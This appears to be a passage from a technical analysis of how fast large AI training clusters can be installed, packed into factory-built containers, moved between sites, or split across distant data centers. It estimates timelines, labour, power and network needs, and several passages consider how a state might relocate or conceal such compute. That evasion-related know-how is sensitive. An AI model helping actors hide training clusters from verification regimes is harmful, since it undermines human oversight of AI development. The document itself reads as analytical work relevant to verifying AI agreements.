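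Nvidia's announcement says only that training had begun by the end of the 19 days, but people often misread the figure. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as counting the days "from the moment that we decided to go." Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* describes them as the time xAI took to set up all 100,000 GPUs, which would have required 82 racks a day.

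On July 22, 2024, Musk announced that the cluster was live. If training began that day, the first rack arrived around July 3. He later announced that the 122-day project had brought Colossus online over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September (Fortune, 2024). Work must therefore have begun in early May, so xAI spent about 60 days, half of the project, on the building before any racks arrived.

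Neither announcement gave the number of GPUs training on day 19. Data Center Dynamics (2024) cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that about 32,000 GPUs were at the site in late July. The outlet doubted that training had started, because debugging takes time. Nvidia's statement would have been true even if only a few racks were running one job, so 32,000 is best treated as an upper limit. The site's 8 MW of grid power was enough for fewer than 6,000 H100s, and the rest depended on gas turbines.

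It is also unclear when all 100,000 first worked together. Semafor reported in late September that xAI was running them all at once, about 12 weeks after the first rack arrived. It also quoted a report in The Information earlier that month that Musk might be overstating how many worked as a single cluster. Lockwood mentions a rumor that the four halls were not designed to run as one system. But in September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues described Colossus as the largest fully operational single cluster outside Google, so xAI had probably joined the halls by then if they were ever separate.

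Doubling the cluster took 154 days, rather than 92, if the count starts when the first half was finished. xAI gives 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to 200,000 GPUs in February 2025, and the first half took 122 of those days. The 122-day and 92-day figures therefore leave about two months unaccounted for. xAI may have paused, or it may have started the 92-day count when the new racks began to arrive.

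xAI also started with a good deal already in place. The former appliance factory had a roof, a floor and, according to Lockwood, a substation that could deliver up to 50 MW. A 16-inch gas main supplied the generators. Supermicro and Dell delivered finished racks. xAI's engineers were already training models on about 16,000 H100s rented from Oracle, so they had working software before their own machines arrived. Kennedy credits the speed to a surge of experts from different companies working together.

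| Case | GPUs | Days | GPUs per day | Racks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first rack to late July | up to 32,000 | 19 | up to 1,700 | up to 26 |
| Colossus, first rack to Labor Day | 100,000 | 61 | 1,600 | 26 |
| Colossus, first rack to late September | 100,000 | 84 | 1,200 | 19 |
| Colossus doubling, xAI's count | 100,000 | 92 | 1,100 | 17 |
| Colossus doubling, from Labor Day | 100,000 | 154 | 650 | 10 |
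| Meta's five emptied data centers | 129,000 | 180 (assumed) | 720 | 45 small racks |
| Small rental cluster | 1,024 | 14 | 73 | 1 |

The rack rates for Colossus assume that every rack holds 64 GPUs, although Kennedy saw only Supermicro's half of the racks. The last row also assumes 64-GPU racks, and uses Patel and Nishball's allowance of two weeks to install a cluster that has already passed its factory tests. A cluster 50 times larger would take less than 50 times as long, because an owner can hire more crews and run many of the steps in parallel.

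At 19 to 26 racks a day, installing 695 racks would take 27 to 37 days. xAI was also waiting for power and new GPUs, so a crew with a prepared site and the racks already on trucks should be faster. But nobody has shown that a crew can install 70 to 100 liquid-cooled racks a day. Twitter's movers took out more than 230 racks a day, but they didn't have to make the racks work together.

### Slower starts with the GB200

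Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks were much harder to get working. In *Three Weeks in Batam*, the engineer rikkisnah describes helping Oracle bring up the network for GB200 racks at an Indonesian site in March 2025. Nvidia's documentation was incomplete, and the team sometimes had to write the procedures as it went. Nvidia and Oracle engineers worked on each problem together. After three weeks they had tested the network with real workloads and fixed the worst bottlenecks, but some problems remained. The account doesn't give the number of racks, so we can't calculate an installation rate from it, but it shows that getting a new kind of machine working can take skilled engineers weeks after the racks are in place.

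Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, calls the GB200 rack "super touchy." If a technician pushes a tray in too quickly and bends a pin, the operator has to take the whole rack out of service for repair. That risk is another reason to keep the trays in place during a move. Shaking on the road might also loosen the rack's internal connections, so the single-rack tests should check every link between its 72 GPUs.

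Lockwood also notes that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first model trained partly on GB200s until December 2025. This 14-month gap is a poor measure of installation time because it includes waiting for more racks, training the model and preparing it for release.

Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200s would be a better comparison, but Ardestani and colleagues focus on its power supply and don't report how long it took to start up or how often its parts failed. They say Meta begins planning 6 to 12 months before a new accelerator goes on sale and starts installing the network and cooling before the chips arrive. Meta and xAI, two of the best-equipped companies in the industry, therefore both did much of the work before their racks arrived.

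Nvidia claims that the compute trays in Vera Rubin racks, which have no internal cables, are up to 18 times faster to assemble and service than the previous ones. This would mostly help factories, since an owner moving whole racks doesn't take the trays apart, but it could also help an owner if many trays arrived damaged. If repairing a tray normally took two person-hours, repairing 250 would take 500 person-hours, or about 28 with Nvidia's maximum claimed speedup.

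### What carries over from the old site

A moved cluster's main advantage over a new one is that its weakest parts have already failed. New electronics break down most often in their first weeks. Patel and Nishball recommend running a new cluster hot at the factory for at least three to four weeks to find the weak parts, and report that clusters without this testing can be far less reliable. Racks that have trained models for a year don't need that step again, although a few parts will probably fail when the crew turns the racks back on.

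The software can move almost unchanged. The operators already know which versions work together, which helps because some faults are hard to find. For example, the Beam team started with a version of Nvidia's communication library that had a bug, so the training software received no error when a network card failed. A team that has already found such problems can spend its first days at the new site looking for dirty fibers and damaged racks.

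The network's addresses and map may have to change. The software that assigns work needs a map of which GPUs share a switch, so that it can place the work that exchanges the most data on GPUs that are close together. For certain messages, Patel and Nishball estimate the performance loss from a poor assignment at 20 to 30 percent. The owner could avoid most changes to the addresses and map by putting each rack in the same relative position as before. The crew could then also order fibers in the right lengths before the move. In a building with a different shape, the operators would need to make a new map and check it against the cables.

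The most serious loss may be the manufacturer's help, since Nvidia's engineers worked on both Colossus and the Batam cluster. A state that lost this help would also have trouble getting repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, and many of these failures required the vendor's help. If the owner could not repair half of them, the cluster would lose 1 to 2.5 percent of its machines each month. It could still complete a training run of several months but would slowly shrink unless the owner had stored enough spare parts.

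## Factory-built and containerized data centers

An owner can avoid much of the work of installing racks on site by having a factory build and test them in containers, then truck the containers to the site. In October 2026 Nvidia claimed that this could cut installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. The claim is believable for a single unit, but Nvidia's partners don't expect to deliver any until early 2027. Fifty thousand accelerators would fill about 100 units, and crews would still have to connect the units into one network on site.

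### Containers before AI

In 2006, the computer maker Sun Microsystems presented Project Blackbox, a data center in a 20-foot shipping container. It held eight racks and needed only electricity, chilled water and a network connection. Google revealed in 2009 that it had been running servers in containers since 2005. Microsoft also opened a data center in Chicago in 2009. Trucks dropped off 40-foot containers on its ground floor, each holding about 2,000 servers.

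The large cloud companies later went back to ordinary data halls, probably because containers saved them too little work. Air-cooled racks already arrived full of servers, and a crew could roll one in and plug it in within an hour or two. A container's owner still had to provide power, chilled water and fiber, and technicians had to do repairs in a very narrow passage. Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) add in *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* that a container's fixed layout limits how much computing power it can hold.

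Containers remained in use mostly at the "edge", meaning places such as factories and remote bases that need a small data center nearby. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) describes one with four racks and its own battery backup.

Factory assembly is more attractive for AI racks because they are much harder to install than ordinary ones, and few people can install them. The cloud company Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract workers to its campus in Abilene, Texas, which needed more than 9,000 workers at its peak. Bontigui and colleagues count over 1,000 sites, with more than 61 GW of capacity, that use some kind of factory-built section. Most products on the market are power and cooling modules, though, and containers full of accelerators are still unusual.

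### What moves into the factory

A current AI container typically arrives with its racks bolted down and connected to power, coolant pipes and switches. The foundations, the substation or generators, and the fiber to other units are outside the container. The equipment that sheds the heat is also outside, except in some small edge units.

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving as much electrical and cooling work as possible into a factory cuts the on-site labor for that work from about 12,000 hours per megawatt in a conventional AI hall to 4,500. Hours for licensed electricians fall by about 85 percent. For 50,000 GB300s and their supporting machines, which draw roughly 100 MW, the total would fall from 1.2 million hours to 450,000. Six hundred people working 60-hour weeks would finish in about 12 weeks instead of 33.

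These figures also suggest that the estimates for converting an existing building, about 71,000 hours for the electrical work and pipes combined, may well be too low. A commercial hall has backup generators, fire protection and thousands of monitored sensors that a state in a hurry could leave out, and an existing building may already have some of the cooling plant. But a seventeenfold gap in labor is hard to explain by these differences alone.

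Commissioning is harder to move to the factory. The industry usually divides it into levels, and a factory can complete only the first, which checks that each unit works on its own. At the site, crews inspect and anchor the unit, start each system separately, test its performance, and then run everything together while simulating failures such as a loss of grid power. This last test has to happen on site because the grid connection, generators and batteries are connected only there. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that full commissioning takes three to eight months. Checking that every sensor and control panel reports correctly is often the slowest part.

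They also write that some projects meet schedules of six to nine months partly by cutting commissioning short. A state that only needed a cluster to run for a few months might accept the extra breakdowns that result.

Vendors claim much larger time savings than Bontigui and colleagues found. Vertiv advertises up to 85 percent faster deployment for one product, but the figure covers only the overhead power bars and the panels that separate hot and cold air. Schneider Electric claims 60 percent for its power and cooling modules. Bontigui and colleagues rebuilt the schedule of a 50 MW hall from groundbreaking and found a saving of about 36 percent, which shortens it from 18–24 months to 12–18 months. Containers or other complete units could shorten it to about 12 months. These times exclude permitting, which a government could waive.

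### Nvidia's DSX POD

NVIDIA (2026) announced the DSX POD, a set of tested plans (a "reference design") that other companies build from, on October 21 at its conference in Berlin. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), each unit holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, or 504 GPUs, with their network, cooling and electrical equipment. NVIDIA has 17 partners for the design, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Schneider Electric and Vertiv. The DSX POD is different from the Vera Rubin POD, which is NVIDIA's name for its block of 40 racks.

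It isn't clear whether the seven racks and all the other equipment share one container. ServerNews describes a single containerized unit, while Nvidia refers to "standardized containers." One 40-foot container could probably hold everything. Seven racks side by side take up about 4.2 meters of its 12-meter length and weigh 12.7 tonnes, and the empty container weighs about four tonnes. An American truck can carry a module of about 24 US tons (22 tonnes) without a permit, which leaves roughly five tonnes for pumps, pipes, switches and electrical equipment. Researchers at UC Davis have designed a unit that fits 1.5 MW of AI computing into the same volume. Each POD therefore probably uses one container, but a manufacturer might put some of the cooling or power equipment in a second.

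The seven racks would draw 1.3 to 1.7 MW at the published 190 to 240 kW per rack. A complete Vera Rubin site with the same number of GPUs would need about 2.2 MW, including storage and cooling, if Supermicro's power allowance is scaled to that size.

DSX POD takes 800-volt direct current, whereas most data halls distribute 415-volt alternating current. An existing data center is unlikely to have the converters this requires, so a site that is ready for GB300 racks may not be ready for a DSX POD. Engineers also have much less experience with 800-volt systems, and Bontigui and colleagues wrote in July that none of the reference designs for them were "well baked yet."

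Jensen Huang counted Nvidia's claimed 14 days from the start of deployment to the first tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, according to *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间* (郑, 2026). In a written statement quoted in *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026), he promised only a reduction "from months to weeks."

Installing one unit in 14 days looks achievable. Setting the container on its foundation and anchoring it might take a day. Connecting power, coolant and fiber could take three days, and filling and leak-testing the coolant loop another two. Starting the racks and testing them individually might take two more, and a full-load run three, for a total of 11 days. That leaves only three days for problems, but the factory should already have found most of them.

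The six-month baseline that Nvidia uses for comparison is more doubtful. Nvidia said training at Colossus, which didn't use containers, began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Measured from a similar starting point, DSX POD would be five days faster than Colossus. Six months may be typical for a company installing its first large cluster, but an experienced crew at a prepared site would need far less time.

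The 14 days also exclude most of the project. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says AI Factory Deployment Could Take As Little As 14 Days* (2026), the unit still has to connect to the site's own power, cooling and network. Nvidia expects site teams to prepare the foundations, power and outside connections while the factory builds the containers. The wait for chips and the factory work both come before the 14 days begin. A single DSX POD could also produce its first tokens without exchanging data with the other 99, so the claim covers inference on one unit but not the time needed to get 100 of them training one model.

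Nobody can check the claim yet because the first deliveries are targeted for early 2027, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia says the design is for customers who want hundreds of megawatts quickly. But analysts at the research firm IDC thought it suited government projects that need physically isolated hardware, small specialized AI projects, and edge computing, according to ServerNews.

### Other products and when their clocks start

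Crusoe has gone further than most companies in building containers for AI. Its Spark units supply about one megawatt each. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, a post on ambitioncapital's investor blog, reports that Crusoe makes them in a 352,000-square-foot factory in Brighton, Colorado, and can deploy them in as little as three months. Crusoe first installed four in Nevada for the battery recycler Redwood Materials, beside a 12 MW microgrid (a small local power system), and later announced an expansion to 24. The expanded site would have only about a fifth of the power that 50,000 GB300s need.

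Duos Edge AI sells larger pods that hold up to 576 Nvidia GPUs each. They take about six months to deploy, compared with two to three years for a conventional data center, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum report. The pods use liquid cooling and stand on a simple concrete pad, and an owner can network several together. Duos has a contract to deploy 2,304 GPUs for the cloud company Hydra Host, which would fill four pods. Duos claims that its pods cost about half as much per megawatt as larger facilities.

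The Korean company LG CNS plans a campus in Busan with 50 containers and more than 28,000 GPUs, much closer in scale to the clusters considered here. The project would show how fast containers can be installed. It would also be a good test of whether dozens of them can work on a single training run, if LG builds the campus as one cluster rather than renting the containers to separate customers.

Microsoft and Amazon also sell modular data centers. *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026) contrasts them with Nvidia's design because they are aimed at edge computing. Microsoft's Azure Modular Datacenter fits in a standard 40-foot container, so it can cross any US state line without a permit or fly in a C-17 military transport. A government could put accelerators in one, but Microsoft did not design it for large training clusters.

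Amazon's Project Houdini is more relevant, although it doesn't use containers. Factories in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka build sections of a data hall about 45 feet long, with the wiring and fittings already in place. Amazon then installs its servers in them. According to Bontigui and colleagues, this cuts the work before the servers go in from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. The project's target for the time from the start of construction to the first server room is still about 25 weeks. Both figures can be correct because they cover different periods, so other claims in this market are hard to compare without knowing which period each one covers.

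| Product | Size | Claimed time | When the clock starts | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DSX POD | 504 GPUs | 14 days | start of deployment at a prepared site | none; first deliveries due in early 2027 |
| Crusoe Spark | about 1 MW | 3 months | unclear | 4 units in Nevada, with 24 planned |
| Duos pod | up to 576 GPUs | about 6 months | unclear, probably the order | contract for 2,304 GPUs |
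| LG CNS, Busan | 50 units, over 28,000 GPUs | about 6 months | unclear, probably the order | planned |
| Amazon Houdini | hall sections without servers | 2–3 weeks | building ready for fitting out | early ones in Texas and Indiana |
| Amazon Houdini | first server room | about 25 weeks | start of construction | same |

Reported times for other products vary just as widely. Techzine's *Containerized data centers help avoid many pitfalls in AI deployments* reports that HPE and its Dutch partner Contour expect to finish a site three times faster than the usual three years, or in about a year. *Could Modular Data Centers Solve AI’s Power Crunch?* (Becher, 2026) describes container-style pods deployed in weeks. The shorter times most likely cover only installation, while the longer ones also include preparing the site and building the units.

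Fluidstack, which runs clusters for AI developers, has a target of 400 MW in six months for its factory-built Blackbird design, or about 67 MW a month. xAI added cooling at Colossus 2 faster than that, so the pace seems possible for a company that already has land, power and a large stock of equipment.

Scientific Computing World's *Runware packs 1MW of AI inference into a 20-foot container* describes a pod with around 1,200 GPUs. Runware says that if one pod loses power, cooling or its network connection, it can send the work to another. This works because inference consists of many separate requests. In a training run, the failure of one container would stop all the others, so Runware's pods are a better guide to how a state might hide inference capacity than to how it might rebuild a training cluster.

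Meta has concentrated on the building instead. In July 2025 it announced plans for aluminum-framed fabric halls at its New Albany campus, and eight were standing by April 2026. Each covers about 125,000 square feet (11,600 square meters), which is ample floor space for 695 NVL72 racks. Meta still had to supply power and cooling and test everything inside. A state with racks and equipment in storage could use a similar fabric hall as its powered shell.

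### A hundred containers on one site

The number of units depends on the chips inside. A one-megawatt Crusoe unit would power about 420 GB300s in standard racks, including cooling and support, or about 550 GB200s at Meta's reduced power setting. The Duos figures in the next table are based on GB200-class chips, each counted as 2.4 H100s.

Two methods give different estimates of how many H100s a DSX POD is equivalent to. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists 140 petaflops (140 million billion calculations a second) for eight Rubin GPUs training in an 8-bit number format, or 17.5 each. An H100 peaks at about two petaflops in the same format, so by peak speed a Rubin is equivalent to 8.8 H100s and a DSX POD to about 4,500. If Rubin's gain over Blackwell in real training is only half its gain in peak speed, a POD is equivalent to about 2,100.

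| | DSX POD | Duos pod | Crusoe Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per unit | 504 | 576 | 420–550 |
| Units for 50,000 accelerators | 100 | 87 | 90–120 |
| H100-equivalents per unit | 2,100–4,500 | about 1,400 | 1,000–1,300 |
| Units to match 50,000 H100s | 12–24 | 37 | 38–50 |

The last row may matter more than the second. Even on the lower estimate, a state could replace an exposed cluster of 50,000 H100s with two dozen containers. A large warehouse could hide that many, but it would need up to about 50 MW of power.

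A hundred containers would cover two hectares, not counting the substation and cooling equipment. This assumes 200 square meters per container, which seems reasonable given the space needed around each for cranes, pipes and maintenance. If each container sits on a concrete pad of 30 square meters, 30 cm thick, the pads would take 900 cubic meters of concrete, or a little over 100 mixer loads. On level ground a crew could probably pour them in a week and start placing containers a week or two later, once the concrete is strong enough. Burying the pipes and cables between the pads would take longer. Bontigui and colleagues allow four to six months for the groundworks of a conventional 50 MW hall.

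One truck can carry each container, provided the finished unit isn't far over the weight limit. Loads slightly over the limit need permits, which cost $15 to $100 per state. Width is a bigger problem, because American trucks need a permit for loads wider than 8.5 feet. A standard container fits within that limit, but a wider purpose-built one doesn't. Loads wider than about 16 feet can require a review of every bridge on the route, which takes one to three weeks in each state. A government could give its own convoy priority, but someone would still have to check the bridges.

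Insurance may prevent a private company from loading seven racks on one truck. Bontigui and colleagues report that owners sometimes ship valuable AI racks only one or two at a time because insurers won't cover more in a single accident. The 504 accelerators in seven racks, with their share of the site, are worth about $42 million at Colossus 2's cost per GPU. A truck carrying a large backup-power module tipped over in West Virginia on its way to a data center. A government could accept the risk of losing 1 percent of its cluster in such an accident.

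The supporting equipment could fill more trucks than the computers. One Schneider power module rated at 500 kW weighs 50,000 lb (23 tonnes), and a site that powered every DSX POD through such modules would need three or four per POD, or up to 400 in total. With 2 MW modules like those that the data center company Aligned uses, it would need about 100. Leaving out most of the backup power would eliminate many of these truckloads. The dry coolers would add perhaps another 100 or 200 truckloads.

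At the site, cranes lift the containers onto the pads. If a crane can place eight a day, four cranes would finish 100 in a little over three days. A crane's capacity falls sharply with distance. Bontigui and colleagues describe one large model that can lift about 600 tons at a radius of 7 meters but only 10 tons at 104 meters. The cranes therefore have to move along the rows, and the layout has to leave room for them. Hiring a crane costs $5,000 to $25,000 a day, a tiny fraction of the price of the accelerators.

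The network is more likely to delay the cluster. If the lowest of the three layers of switches is inside the containers, a third of the 150,000 links arrive already installed, or two thirds if each container also has its own second layer. Crews would still have to lay 50,000 to 100,000 links on site. At 15 minutes per link, with 150 people on duty around the clock, this would take three and a half to seven days. Cables that bundle many fibers into one connector could shorten the work considerably. Distance shouldn't be a problem, because a two-hectare field is only about 140 meters across and common optical modules reach 500 meters.

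After that, the operators have to test the whole network and run the cluster at full load, as they would in a hall. Factory testing should reduce the number of bad racks and loose connections, but it can't find dirt in fibers that crews lay afterwards.

### How fast factories could build them

The supply of accelerators limits production first. One hundred DSX PODs need 700 Vera Rubin racks, or about three weeks of Nvidia's December shipments. The containers are simpler, but their manufacturers are busy. Vertiv's modular products had lead times of more than 12 months in July 2026, according to Bontigui and colleagues, and the big manufacturers were turning away small orders. Customizing a design can add about eight weeks.

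A government could put its own order ahead of other customers' orders, so build time matters more than the queue. Suppose each container spends four weeks in the factory, including one week of testing. A factory with 25 assembly bays would finish about 25 containers a month and take four months to finish 100. Four such factories would finish 100 in one month if they had the racks and enough trained workers.

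Testing at full load takes a lot of power. To finish 100 units in a month, the factories would be testing about 23 at any time. At 1.7 MW each, these would draw nearly 40 MW, and the factories would have to remove the same amount of heat. A plant that was making metal boxes a year earlier is unlikely to have that much spare power and cooling. It could instead test a few racks at a time, but then the crew would find more of the faults at the site.

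An owner with time to prepare can avoid these limits by building the units over several years and storing them. The data center company QTS already keeps electrical and cooling equipment in about seven million square feet of warehouses in Kansas, so it doesn't have to order it after a customer signs. Containers without accelerators could be stored in a similar warehouse and attract little attention. Accelerators are harder to stockpile because they are expensive and lose much of their advantage within two or three years.

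### Putting old racks into containers

An owner could also move racks from an exposed site into containers already at the new site. At seven racks per container, a GB300 cluster would fill 100 containers. The containers would have to suit the specific rack. HPE's version is 2.5 meters tall, which is too tall for an ordinary shipping container but would fit through the doors of the taller "high-cube" type with about 8 cm to spare. The passages in front of and behind the row would total only about 1.3 meters in width, so pulling out a tray would be awkward. A wider enclosure would leave more room but might need a permit to travel by road.

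The connections are another obstacle. GB300 racks use alternating current, so they couldn't plug into an 800-volt DSX POD without changes to the power system. Their coolant hoses and mounting points might also be in the wrong places. An owner that wanted this option would have to order empty containers designed for its existing racks, and the order could reveal its plans.

Thirty crews working in shifts could fit the racks into 100 containers in three days. This assumes that placing a rack and connecting its power and coolant takes nine person-hours, as it would in a hall, so the seven racks in each container need 63 person-hours. Only about three people can work in a container at the same time, so each container takes 21 hours. But the owner would lose the main advantage of containers, because the factory would never have tested the racks in them.

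Prefabricated halls seem better suited to old racks. Schneider's EcoStruxure Pod comes with overhead power bars, coolant pipes and cable trays for up to 40 racks, and the owner rolls the racks in. Eighteen pods would hold 695 GB300 racks. The pods need a building around them, so they are best seen as a faster way to fit out a powered shell.

### Moving a filled container again

A filled container should be easier to move than the separate racks inside it. The crew would shut down the racks, disconnect the power, hoses and outside fibers, brace anything that could swing, and lift the container onto a truck. If this takes 40 person-hours per container, 100 containers would take 4,000 person-hours, less than half of what 695 separate racks would take. Four cranes could load the containers in a little over three days. Leaving would be only slightly faster than with loose racks, but the crew would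 save several days at the destination because the racks and many of their cables would still be in place.

A container also solves some transport problems. Its insulation and a small heater could keep the coolant above 10°C in winter, so the crew wouldn't have to drain every rack. The container also keeps out dust and rain, and the manufacturer can design the mountings for road transport. NVIDIA requires the whole DSX POD system to stay within its specifications during both transportation and operation.

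There are several precedents, but none is very close. Bitcoin miners have moved containers of air-cooled machines between oil fields and between countries. These machines work independently, so if a few break on the way, it hardly affects the rest. INL planned to move its container to another laboratory building, connect it to a portable power system that can handle about 250 kW, and repeat its experiments there. This would be a second move of a working computer, though the distance is short and the power is about a sixth of a DSX POD's.

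Aligned trucked a 3 MW module about 3,000 km, from Utah to Omaha and back, with instruments measuring the forces on it. The company's modules mostly contain power and cooling equipment, so this one probably held no accelerators. Nautilus moved an entire data center 50 miles by barge to a port in California. These trips show that large assemblies can travel, but they didn't test the thousands of fine connections in a liquid-cooled AI rack.

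The racks would also be older on a second trip. Seals and hoses that had been exposed to warm coolant for a year might leak after a day of vibration, and they wouldn't get a factory inspection before leaving. The crew could pressure-test each container for leaks before departure and again on arrival, which would take perhaps a day at each end.

The new site would need matching pads, pipes and power connections, as well as the upper layers of the network. A state could build two or three such sites and move one set of containers between them. But each spare site for 100 DSX PODs would need up to 220 MW of power and cooling capacity, which would sit idle most of the time. The containers could therefore move only between sites that the state had already equipped at great expense.

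## Dividing the accelerators among smaller sites

An owner that can't find one site with enough power could divide the accelerators among several smaller sites and connect them by optical fiber. Fifty thousand H100s need about 70 MW, or about 7 MW at each of ten sites. Small sites are easier to find and equip, and ten of them run finished models about as well as one large site. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is harder to divide because all the accelerators have to keep working from the same parameters.

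### Where 5 to 10 MW is available

A utility can often supply 5 to 10 MW from the medium-voltage lines that already serve factories, so a site that size may not need large transformers. The biggest loads also wait longest for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the wait at more than 55 months for American requests of 200 MW or more. Five container-sized engines and a spare could generate the 12 MW that 5,000 GB300s need, and about six rented chillers could cool the chips.

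Many existing data centers are large enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. That estimate predates most of the AI building boom, so the number is probably well above 500 now, perhaps over 1,000.

Smaller rented data centers use 57 percent of their capacity on average, so a 10 MW site would have 4.3 MW to spare, enough for about 3,000 H100s. Seventeen such sites could take the whole cluster without displacing other users. A government willing to switch off those users would need only seven sites for H100s, or twelve for GB300s. As with a single site, air-cooled H100s would be the easiest to place.

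### How much data crosses at each step

The simplest way to divide training is to give each site a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text. Engineers call this data parallelism. At every step, each site calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to adjust it. The sites then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. If the sites form a ring, each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, however many sites there are. The time this takes is

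exchange time = parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed + round-trip delay

A trillion-parameter model with 16 bits per number has a gradient of 16 terabits. Light travels a kilometer of fiber in about 5 microseconds, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart adds only about 10 milliseconds. Suppose the calculations for one step take 10 seconds, and the accelerators sit idle while the sites exchange gradients.

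| Link speed | Exchange time | Training speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 6% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 38% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 86% |
| 51 terabits per second | 0.3 seconds | 97% |

The last row is the capacity of a single pair of fibers carrying 64 wavelengths at 800 gigabits per second each, the equipment that Epoch AI assumes. A simulation in *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives almost the same result. Each simulated wavelength carries 52 billion 16-bit values a second over 1,000 km, so 64 wavelengths would carry a trillion values in 0.3 seconds.

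Real training software starts sending the first parts of the gradient while the accelerators are still calculating the rest, which can keep much of the exchange from adding to the training time. But many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. If a trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters, the calculations might take 1 second instead of 10, but the gradient would be just as large. The same pair of fibers would then cut training speed to 76 percent, unless the software could overlap the exchange with the calculations.

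Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, a 72-trillion-parameter model trained at 23 sites on a 4,800 km network. With links of 6,000 terabits per second, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, compared with almost 5 seconds of calculation. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. This is a paper design, but judging by these costs, a state able to afford 50,000 accelerators could probably also afford the fiber.

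### Keeping most traffic inside each site

Large clusters also divide their work in ways other than data parallelism. For example, they split individual layers of the model among GPUs, which then have to exchange results many times within each step. That traffic has to stay on the fast connections inside a site. Each site can add up its own GPUs' gradients and send only the total to the other sites.

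NVIDIA tested this approach in 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters. It divided 3,072 GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart, with a measured round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. The two sites together trained at over 96 percent of the speed of a single site with the same number of GPUs. NVIDIA was testing its own software, with only two sites and a sixteenth as many GPUs as the clusters considered here, but the result is still good evidence that distance alone slows training only slightly if the link is fast enough.

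Meta has trained on many more GPUs over much shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that the company has run jobs on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4, its 2025 model. The links between buildings could carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic that the networks inside could send, which was enough because only 11.3 percent of the traffic had to leave a building. The paper describes GPU utilization as high but does not report how much dividing the jobs among buildings slowed them.

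They also tested longer distances with spools of fiber and simulations. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, raising the delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, about the delay of 200 km of fiber, lengthened each training step by 7 percent. When the network also lost 0.02 percent of its data packets, the same increase lengthened each step by 30 percent, because the machines had to wait for lost packets to cross the distance again. Meta loses packets between regions more than 20 times as often as within a building. A hastily assembled link with dirty connectors could therefore lose enough packets to slow training much more than its length alone would.

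The best way to divide the work depends on the model. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds different layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Li and colleagues found that over very low-bandwidth links, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster than data parallelism for a model with 128 experts. For a smaller model that used all its parameters, data parallelism was 28 percent faster. An owner might have to reorganize its training software for the new sites, which could take experienced engineers days or weeks.

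Manufacturers now sell equipment for such links. Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS, announced in August 2025, adapts the company's Ethernet network to the distance between sites. Nvidia claims that it nearly doubles the speed at which GPUs at different sites exchange data. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on similar networks. In October, Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) presented a new Meta switch in *OCP Summit 2026*. It has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, and half its ports would fill the pair of fibers in the example.

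The cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two data centers over 83 km of dark fiber, which is unused cable already in the ground. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an announcement by one of WhiteFiber's suppliers, gives the link a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. At that capacity, the trillion-parameter gradient would cross in about 0.12 seconds. Another supplier, DriveNets, calls it the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind (Haim, *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, 2026).

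Microsoft is building on a far larger scale. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, with more than 120,000 miles of new fiber laid across the United States in a year. In the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft manager describes "a network of sites" supporting a single job. Microsoft gives no figures for how efficiently one training run works across both sites. But the analyst Dylan Patel told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that the company had signed more than $10 billion in fiber deals, which strongly suggests that it expects the sites to work together.

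### Exchanging updates less often

An owner without fast links between sites can let each site train alone for a while and combine the results occasionally. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. All sites start with the same parameters and train separately for, say, 100 steps. Each then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, and the sites average these differences. A second optimizer updates the shared model using this average and the direction of earlier updates. The sites copy the updated model and start again.

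Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100. For the trillion-parameter model, 16 terabits every 1,000 seconds averages 16 gigabits per second, which an ordinary leased line can carry. Later versions send the model in pieces, which spreads the traffic over time instead of overloading the link at each exchange, and use 4 bits per number instead of 16. Reddy also found that training can tolerate an unreliable link. In a simulation with a tiny model, missing 2 percent of the exchanges made no clear difference to the result, and missing 10 percent raised the model's error by about 2.4 percent.

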